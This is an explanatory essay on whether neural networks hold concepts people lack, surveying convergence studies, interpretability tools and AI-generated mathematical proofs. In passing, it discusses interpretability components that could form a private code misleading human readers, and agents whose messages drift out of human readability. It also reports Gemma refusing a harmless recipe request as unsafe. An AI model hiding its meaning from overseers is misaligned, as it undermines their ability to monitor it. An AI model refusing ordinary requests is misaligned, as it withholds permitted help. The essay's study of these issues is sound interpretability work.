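Some of the similarity that researchers had found between networks came from how they measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which bigger networks get higher scores without agreeing more. First, bigger networks can have wider layers, which produce more activations for each input. With a fixed number of inputs, global measures such as CKA give unrelated representations a score above zero, and this score rises with width. Second, bigger networks can have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance results will look better than the best of 50.

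Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they treated the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed as the new zero. If that threshold is τ and the real score is *s*, the calibrated score is

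(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of captioned pictures as Huh's team. Before calibration, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability was 0.86. After calibration it fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in the score with model size. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They saw the same pattern when they compared language models with networks trained on video, as long as those networks were large enough.

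Even among nearby inputs, the networks agreed on which were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly finds that agreement weakens as researchers require a closer match in the similarities between inputs.

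This loss may not matter much for the question of shared concepts. A concept groups some things together and leaves others out, and two networks can form the same groups while disagreeing about the distances between them. It matters more how fine the shared groups are. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a husky's nearest neighbours may be whatever other dogs are included. With a million pictures, they would be other huskies in similar poses, and two networks would have to agree on much subtler points to list the same ten nearest neighbours. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) went from about a thousand samples to millions, the agreement between vision and language models fell substantially, leaving a coarse overlap in meaning.

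The same paper also casts doubt on whether newer language models still agree better with vision models as they become more capable. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that they do if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model agree far less than two models trained on the same kind of data. The networks therefore seem to share broad categories, but there is much weaker evidence that they share fine distinctions, where unfamiliar concepts would be easier to miss.

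Shared design may also account for some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found a CKA score of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights were still random. Models with the same design therefore treat the same sentence in similar ways before they have learned anything. The paper concludes that the agreement between trained models is left over from their shared design and the shared statistics of language. The scores alone don't establish this, because training could have replaced the original resemblance with a new one based on what the models learned. But they do show that a high score alone isn't evidence that two models have discovered the same facts.

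### Comparisons with the human brain

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence of convergence extends to the human brain, although researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to. The clearest example is in early vision, where cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short edges at particular angles, and most networks trained on natural photographs learn similar edge detectors in their first layer. Jacob Cannell cited this example in a reply to Sotala as a case where the same organisation suits both cells and computers.

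People's brains also resemble each other at a more abstract level. Sotala describes an experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, who scanned 12 people while they looked at the names of tools and dwellings and at drawings of the same things. For each person, the researchers trained a program on the other 11 people's scans from reading the names, then used it to classify that person's scans from looking at the drawings. It reliably told tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12. Sotala suggested using the same method to compare people with machines.

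Pierucci and colleagues describe the hypothesis that features shared by many separately trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features found in only one network may not. If so, many of the strangest features would be accidents of a single network, like the Columbia team's pendulum variables. Researchers could then prioritize features that many networks share but that have no match in the brain, since these would be better candidates for alien concepts than features found only once.

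But these comparisons are easy to get wrong. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of similarity measure can change which networks look most like the brain. Researchers also often test a network by using its activations to predict brain responses, and a network with enough activations can predict them well without being brain-like. A failure to find a match is even weaker evidence, because a scanner averages over huge numbers of cells and could easily miss a concept that the brain does have.

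### Agreement that leaves people out

Pierucci and colleagues point out that separately trained systems could arrive at the same internal distinction and still leave us without an adequate way to describe it. Some people expect powerful AI systems to converge on something very different from human thought. Ultraviolet markings are a mild example from nature. Bees and many birds can both see them, which is good evidence that the markings are real, but people still can't see them.

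Convergence would therefore rule out the explanation that a strange feature is an accident of one machine. If ten networks of different designs all relied on the same variable that humans could not interpret, there would be more reason to include that variable in the absolute conception than to include green.

We can't safely infer from agreement between systems that the world dictated the result, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't establish a single underlying reality, since networks may be picking up the same spurious correlations. It suggests examining how a system uses a representation in its tasks, which is also how researchers distinguish a representation from a pattern the system doesn't use.

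The data weaken the inference further. Vision networks learn from photographs people chose to take of things that interested them, usually at eye level and in good light. Language models learn from what people chose to write. The captioned pictures in the main comparisons come from Wikipedia, where people chose both the subjects and the words. Human interests could produce much of the agreement between networks trained on such data, even if the world had no preferred concepts.

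A better test would use measurements that nobody had selected for their human interest, such as years of readings from earthquake sensors or ocean buoys. Researchers could train networks of different designs on different instruments, look for features that the networks share, and then see whether people can learn to predict when those features are active. Networks trained on human text wouldn't be suitable because they learn human categories from it. Four language models might all group tomatoes with vegetables because of how people cook, whereas a learner that had studied only plants would probably group them with berries.

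## Searching language models for concepts without a human counterpart

Language models learn human categories from the text they are trained to predict, but interpretability researchers have still searched them for unfamiliar concepts because they include some of the most capable networks ever built. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI in 2019, gave an early reason to expect such concepts. Evan Hubinger described Olah's views that year in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation.

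### Olah's curve

Olah imagined a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. It starts high because the parts of very simple models have plain meanings. For example, in a straight-line model of house prices, one number is the price of an extra square metre. The curve then dips because, Olah thought, small neural networks lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As networks improve, their concepts become clearer and the curve rises again, until about human level. After that, Olah expected networks to use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts" and the curve to fall.

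His evidence for the rise was his experience with image classifiers, where InceptionV1 was both more powerful and easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He had no comparable evidence for the final fall. AlphaZero had already passed human level at chess, but later studies of it fit the curve only loosely. Probes found many human concepts in its network, although researchers could not interpret most of the patterns in its later layers.

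Hubinger suspected that the fall in interpretability would depend on who was interpreting the network. A person working with AI assistants might still understand networks that a person working alone could not. The concepts past the peak would then belong to the third degree of inaccessibility, those too complex to hold in mind without tools. Olah similarly compared successful interpretability to turning a network back into readable computer code, and accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Nobody keeps the whole kernel in mind, though a programmer can understand any part of it.

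Olah also proposed "microscope AI", which comes close to the objective learner. Researchers would train a network only to predict data, then look inside it to find out what it had learned about the world. This would work only as long as people could understand the network's concepts, so according to his own curve, it might stop working when the network had learned the most.

### Explanatory Optimism

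Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hope in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not rely heavily on alien concepts in their strict sense, meaning concepts that nobody can effectively translate. If a network did, interpretability might be hopeless.

According to the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The Weak Principle limits this claim to most of the important behaviour. Both assume that people have plenty of time, notes, tools and concise explanations, and both draw on Deutsch's idea that people are universal explainers.

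Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principles conjectures and give no arguments for their truth. They also leave the complexity class for others to define. If the class contains only intelligences that people can explain, the Strong Principle is true by definition. If it contains every possible intelligence, the principle is as ambitious as Deutsch's claim and lacks the same supporting argument. Interpretability researchers need something like the Weak Principle, since they can't explain networks to people if people can't understand most of what matters in them, but this need isn't evidence that the principle is true.

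Even if the Weak Principle is true, alien concepts may exist. Suppose people could explain a network's behaviour on 999 of every 1,000 inputs, but on the remaining one it used a concept that nobody could grasp. They would understand most of its behaviour, but the network would still have an alien concept.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that language models have concepts without a human counterpart. They call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. Part of their case is a counting argument. Every description a scientist could write down is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could in principle go in a numbered list. If a network's activations could take infinitely many values, no numbered list could include every possible set of its internal states. Some properties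 of those states would therefore have no description.

Real networks store their activations with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and every property of those states can be described if the description can be as long as needed. The argument is then about how long the descriptions must be. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states. Any subset of those states counts as a property, so there are 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. There are only about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, so descriptions of that length could cover at most one property in 10^165.

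However, the network uses almost none of these properties. A neuron in the next layer that takes the ten units as input has ten weights and a threshold. If each is stored as 16 binary digits, the neuron is specified by 176 digits, so it could learn at most 2^176 different distinctions, or about 10^53. Once trained, it makes only one of them, and a layer of a thousand such neurons makes a thousand.

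Each of those distinctions also has a finite description, because the network's weights describe everything it computes. For a model with four billion weights, this description would fill about eight gigabytes. A network can use only representations that its weights can compute, so no network uses the properties that have no finite description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that trained models realise only a small selection of the possible properties, and that only experiments can show whether any of these lie beyond human concepts.

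The counting argument leaves a real worry about length, because the weights might be close to the shortest description of some concept. A person who read those eight gigabytes of numbers would understand no more than the clerk who multiplied by hand. But the same arithmetic applies to people. Ten brain cells that can be on or off have as many possible properties as ten artificial units, and nobody concludes from this that people's brains are full of thoughts they can't understand. People can also have a concept without being able to describe it. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

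### Do researchers find only what they look for?

Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that probes, like those in the physics and chess studies, can find only concepts that researchers already have, and that other methods share this limit. Network Dissection, a method for image classifiers, compares each neuron with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, materials and colours. To find a personality trait inside a language model, researchers start with an English description of the trait, then look for the activations that go with it.

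Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts in neural networks, which could represent information in an enormous number of ways. They compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's reported question of why nobody had seen any aliens in such a large universe. They suggest that researchers find familiar concepts because those are what their tools detect.

One popular tool seems to escape this charge. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that starts without any list of concepts. It rewrites a model's activations, h, as a sum,

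h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each a is the strength of one feature. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature and give it a label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using sparse autoencoders also relies on human theory. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are rarely active and that each lies along a direction. Some versions keep only the strongest features for each input, on the assumption that weakly active features are seldom important. These assumptions can fail. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. An autoencoder that represents features as separate directions could return seven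 features, one for each day, and miss the circle. It might likewise split an unfamiliar concept into pieces that each look ordinary.

Labels add a further bias. Researchers often have an AI system write a label for each direction, then check how well the label predicts the direction's activity in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this check can't distinguish a label that captures what the direction does from one that merely correlates with it. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". Such a feature might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to God.

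The exceptions could mean that the network has a concept slightly different from ours, a possibility that a charitable interpreter would miss. They could also be faults of the autoencoder. Different teams have mapped the same model and found different features, and Barez and colleagues warn that features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start. The usual summary scores don't distinguish these explanations, because autoencoders can score similarly on trained networks and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

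A biased search explains why researchers might have missed alien concepts, but it isn't evidence that the models have any. The same unreliable tools could just as easily make an ordinary concept look alien.

### What would count as finding one

To get round the bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model and leaving the question of meaning until last. Researchers would first look for an internal structure that they could locate again and again across many inputs. They would then change it and see whether the model's behaviour changed:

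P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Z is the strength of the candidate, and δ is the amount by which researchers raise it. "Do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Y is anything they can measure in the output, even if it makes no sense to anyone, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter *a*. They would also push the model by the same amount in random directions, since any large disturbance might affect the output. They would also confirm the effect on data they had not used to find it.

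A candidate would count as a xeno-representation if its location and effects were stable but every attempt to interpret it gave a weak or inconsistent answer. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a picture whose most obvious object turns out to be part of the background. "An expectation that has to be revised" roughly describes all of these, but the model might be using something more exact.

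They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. If a model represents both as lists of activations, their average is a definite point. But any two points have a midpoint, so its existence doesn't show that the model has a concept there. As they say, the point matters only if the model does something with it.

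All their examples are hypothetical, and as of December 2026 nobody has confirmed a real one. Some of the imagined cases would not be alien even if someone found them. One, which they call an "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter, and they concede that people could describe it completely.

The last step of the procedure is also too easy to pass. A label may fail only because people lack a word, a lesson or a tool. Researchers would therefore have to try teaching a candidate concept to people before calling it alien in the strict sense. They could ask people to guess whether the structure was active in each of hundreds of passages, give them the answer after each guess, and see whether their guesses improved on new passages.

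Researchers would also have difficulty showing that an unreadable structure represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a structure as a representation only if it can be wrong. If a model represents "this animal is a dog", researchers should be able to copy the relevant activations into its processing of a cat picture and make it treat the cat as a dog. They know this is a mistake because they know what a dog is. If nobody understood the concept, they could still copy the activations and observe the effect, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the model was now mistaken or had only changed its output.

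### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin words for machine concepts. They think new names also guard against seeing human ideas where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A name such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that the neuron probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways they haven't discovered yet.

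They also built a way to add new words to a language model. The model turns each word in its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers add an invented word with a new embedding, use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and supply pairs of replies, one that fits the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding until the model is more likely to produce the fitting replies than the others, so the word has to express the concept using what the model already contains.

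Most of their tests used a new word to teach the model a human concept, such as a longer reply, but one used a word for the model's own concept of a good answer. They had Gemma, a small language model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them itself, then trained the word "good_M" on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good_M, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely *not* good_M, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest. Its average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured at most part of its preferences, and that part was easy to understand.

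Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked the model what the new words meant. They trained a word on single-sentence answers, then asked a newer version of Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which seemed wrong. But when they asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary English, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini, a larger Google model that had never been given the invented word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because they work as synonyms for models, but people see no connection in meaning.

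Both models associate the word "lack" with brevity, which is a familiar human concept, so only the association is strange. Even that may not be very strange, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out. The study did not ask any people. Both models come from Google, so they may share the association because they share training data or methods.

The same experiments provide a useful check on the search for xeno-representations. For seven simple concepts, the new words moved Gemma an average of 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma questions about each word, had Gemini summarise the answers as a description, and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions worked nearly as well on average, at 83 per cent. But for one concept, the word achieved 103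 per cent and the description only 32.

That concept was frequent use of the word "like". A researcher who found it inside the model without knowing its origin would have seen a stable structure, a strong effect on behaviour, and a poor verbal account of what it meant. It would have looked like a good candidate for a xeno-representation, even though it was a speech habit that many people could have recognised and explained.

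Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for several concepts, the least human of which was a reply to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to its usual reply. Gemma produced such replies 28 per cent of the time when the request included five examples, and 67 per cent of the time when it included the new word. People can define this concept in a sentence, but they can't tell whether a reply fits it just by reading the reply, because they would have to know Gemini's probabilities. Such replies may share a quality that people could learn to recognise, but nobody has yet tested whether a person can learn the concept.

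### Turning activations into English

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a more direct method in 2026, called a natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A verbaliser takes a list of activations, z, and writes a passage of English about it. A reconstructor reads only that passage and tries to produce the original activations. After rescaling both lists to the same length, training rewards the pair with

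r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ)),

where ẑ is the reconstruction. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, so the reward runs from −2 for an unrelated guess up to 0 for a perfect one. If English could not express what was in the activations, the reconstruction should suffer.

The method therefore measures how much of the information in a model's activations is preserved when they are described in text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a version that read activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text recovered about 80 per cent of the variation in the last of them. This result does not by itself show that English can express 80 per cent of what the model represents, or that the other 20 per cent may contain alien concepts.

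Both parts of that are doubtful. The same researchers trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text (a token is a word or part of one), without any description, and it scored 0.64. The descriptions also copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Much of the score could therefore come from quoting what the model had just read and letting the reconstructor work out how a model would react to it. Based on their other tests, the researchers did not think this was a serious problem so far.

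The missing fifth is also hard to interpret. It could contain alien concepts, random noise, or ordinary details that a short passage leaves out, just as a two-line description of a photograph leaves out most of what a person could understand from it.

A high score wouldn't prove that people could understand the description, either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the reward doesn't require the English to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. To prevent this, the method's developers start from a verbaliser that already writes sensible descriptions and penalise it for drifting away from fluent English. But fluent descriptions could still be misleading. If a reconstructor had learned to read "lack" as "brief", using "lack" to mean "brief" would raise the score and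 mislead human readers.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are more orderly than a private code would need to be. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested them on word analogies, of the kind where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", and found that combinations of activations corresponded systematically to combinations of meanings. Such tests can only use meanings that people already have.

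Pierucci and colleagues describe another recent method, the Jacobian lens, which finds the patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in a model's output. These patterns are only part of the model's internal activity, and the rest is less directly available for the model to put into words. Humans may still be able to interpret it, just as physicists can explain how people keep their balance on a bicycle even though the riders can't.

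### What single neurons respond to

Much of the belief that networks are inscrutable is based on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found that the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

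If he is right, people already had the concept but had not thought to try it. He thinks many other neurons look incoherent because they respond to one idea extended in steps. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would find no connection.

Cammarata then tried his approach on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of them. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The estimate comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, so its margin of error would be about four percentage points if the judgements were reliable.

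For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he gives a figure of about 90 per cent. This figure is for neuron poles, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About another 7 per cent of the poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. *I Can See Everything* warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because they measure different things. For the same reason, they give only weak support to the rising part of Olah's curve, although the better model was easier to read.

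Other researchers have returned to studying single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can describe a language model's computation with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. Using neurons avoids one set of human assumptions, because they are already part of the model and researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

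Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. His worry is fair, because a broad enough label can cover almost anything, and "pointed things" is broad. A label is justified if it predicts new cases, and this one passes a few such tests. The neuron doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata calls the language-model results preliminary, and a technical paper with the details is still to come.

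Even if every neuron were readable, a model could still have alien concepts. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's objection that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An alien concept might be a pattern across thousands of neurons, each with a familiar meaning. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would amount to between 40,000 and 80,000 poles. Some may be noise or need a better label, but they are an obvious place to start searching.

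*The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah acknowledging that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". But something that today's tools can't detect might not be hard to understand once a better tool detects it.

### Models that learned from people

Language models are not objective learners. They learn from human text, and later training rewards answers people like. Even if such a model had no alien concepts, a learner that had studied only the physical world might still have them. Finding one in a language model would be more informative, because the concept would have formed despite this human influence.

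Human text contains patterns that its authors never noticed. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace worked out who had written the disputed *Federalist Papers* by counting common words. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" more than ten times as often as James Madison did, and readers had overlooked the difference for well over a century. Tracking thousands of such habits at once helps a language model predict the next word. Each habit is easy to explain, but a distinction that combined all of them might be too complex to hold in mind, and there would be no everyday word for it.

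The human influence may also weaken as training changes. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which AI agents learned to communicate in human language and then received rewards only for completing a shared task. Their messages drifted away from ordinary language while remaining useful to the agents. In other experiments, agents that developed a language from scratch did almost perfectly at their task with messages that people found hard to interpret. If advanced models spend more of their training working with each other, their messages and the distinctions behind them could also drift. However, an unreadable message can express a simple thought. Two agents that have to agree on a red square may invent a code for it that people can't read, even though people understand what a red square is.

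Networks that learn from other kinds of data are closer to the objective learner. Pierucci and colleagues mention TweetyBERT, which learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from unlabelled recordings. Another network maps odour molecules, and the same map predicts how the noses and brains of distantly related animals respond to them. An electronic nose is further from human experience because it registers a chemical as a pattern of readings across many gas sensors. A network trained on those readings could learn useful distinctions between gases that people can't smell and have never named. Chemists could still measure how two of the gases differ and check whether the network's distinction follows from anything they already know.

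## Mathematical and scientific results from AI that people must learn to follow

People can try to understand what an AI system produces without understanding the system itself, just as a chemist can test an electronic nose against known gases without knowing how its network works. Mathematics is a good field for testing whether they succeed, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems, and specialists then had to learn the proofs.

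### Checking a proof and understanding it

Some proofs show at once why a statement is true. Every even number is twice a whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. Other proofs are too long for anyone to grasp at once. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

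Lean is a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the statement and every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. The check does not depend on anyone understanding the argument.

People can also check a proof in this mechanical way. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls being asked as a student to read a manuscript on a result called the switching lemma. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the lemma only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

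A formal proof can't contain a concept that has no translation into human terms. An AI system that introduces a new object in Lean has to define it using existing objects, whose definitions lead back to ones that people wrote. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an *effective* translation, and a definition could be too long to be effective. A reader could also know every concept in a proof and still not see why it works, like the child in Edward's chess example.

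### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a problem called 3-SAT, you set switches to on or off to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule gives an acceptable setting for each of three switches, and you satisfy it by setting at least one of them that way. With 30 switches there are about a billion combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, no method could avoid this kind of growth. Every method would need at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n switches, where c is some constant above zero.

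On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new method. Leaving out less important factors, it is

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 switches and doesn't fall to a half until the number of switches has 78 digits.

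Three scientists spent ten days making the proof more readable before OpenAI released it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Lean had verified the proof the day after the model found it, so this work was for human readers.

Two days after the release, Fortnow pointed readers to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. They simplified the argument by giving up on the fastest possible method, since any method that beats 2^(cn) for every c refutes the hypothesis. By then Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed that the result gives an ordinary computer a faster way to imitate one that is allowed to guess. Drawing a new conclusion from a proof is better evidence of understanding than checking its steps. Within four weeks, *The disproof of the Exponential Time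 Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a rough outline by a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had explained the refutation to a general audience.

So people had failed to find this argument for 27 years, but specialists could learn and simplify it within days. Many had not been looking for it, because they believed the hypothesis. Geekweek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic's model found a nearly identical proof on the same day as OpenAI's. That suggests the main idea comes from the problem rather than the quirks of one model, although both models had probably learned from much the same mathematical literature.

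### A counterexample in five pages

When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, and the plane through its equator turns without tilting. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces, because the rotation never moves a point out of either one. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. The problem is whether every linear transformation of such a space that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space.

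In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that the answer is no. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines how Claude built a transformation without such a subspace. The construction starts with nilpotent transformations on finite-dimensional spaces, which turn every point into zero if you apply them enough times. A simple one shifts a list of numbers to the right, so that (5, 2, 7) becomes (0, 5, 2), then (0, 0, 5), then (0, 0, 0). Claude joined larger and larger spaces of this kind and added small disturbances, so that the transformations approach a single one on an infinite-dimensional space. That transformation has no invariant subspace of the kind in question, although the ones on the finite-dimensional spaces do.

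Mathematics students learn about nilpotent transformations, and people had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. The paper is also short, which the title of Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research", 2026) emphasises. Neither its length nor unfamiliar ideas should therefore keep specialists from following it.

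They may still find it hard to say why the construction works, as Fortnow did with the switching lemma. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation, but it is too early to know whether other mathematicians will find a simple idea in it to use elsewhere.

A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to understand the statement well enough to check that it expresses the intended claim. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the formal proof through three separate checkers. It also traced the statement back through its definitions to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces, since counterexamples were already known in some other Banach spaces.

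### An unfamiliar code

Suppose the host of a dinner wants to divide the guests between two tables so that as many pairs of rivals as possible sit apart. Finding the best arrangement is very hard for a large party, but a standard method guarantees separating at least about 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best arrangement would. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. It implies similar limits for many other problems of this kind.

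OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version for Lean. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood it, and that the same was true of almost all the results released with it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. Aaronson quotes the messages she sent him on the evening of the release in his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

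Many of Moshkovitz's complaints were about bad writing. The paper cited irrelevant work, and it used earlier results without explaining why they could be used when other results seemed to rule this out. The main properties of one component were scattered through the text, so she had to ask an OpenAI model to collect them. She thought nobody could read the paper without such help.

Her other difficulty was with the mathematics. Proofs in this area often encode a message with so much repetition that reading a few digits is enough to catch most attempts to cheat. The long code, for example, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a message. If there are four possible messages, there are 16 such questions, so each encoded message has 16 digits. A noise test then checks whether the answers stay mostly the same when the question changes slightly. Moshkovitz found that the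 AI's proof used a completely new code, which she called "alien craziness", instead of the long code or a known alternative called the short code. The new code is recursive, meaning that it is built by repeating the same procedure on its own results.

This is the closest any of the three proofs comes to an alien concept, but it isn't alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Within hours, Moshkovitz could say what the code was for, roughly how it was built and which familiar codes it differed from, though she had not yet understood why it worked. One would expect a specialist to describe a new idea this way on the first evening, especially after reading a badly written account of it.

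She also suspected there might be another proof using a more natural code, based on half-spaces. If so, the strange code may be peculiar to one machine, like the Columbia program's unreadable pendulum variables. People could then understand why the conjecture is true without learning that code.

Human mathematicians have also written proofs that their colleagues could not follow. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in the same area, even after hearing talks by the people who wrote it. Irit Dinur later found a better proof. Fortnow hopes that people, perhaps working with AI, will find better proofs of some of the new results too.

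### Seventeen million lines

Length was a much greater obstacle to understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, he released 17 million lines of Lean but no readable version, and said his attempt to write one had passed 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

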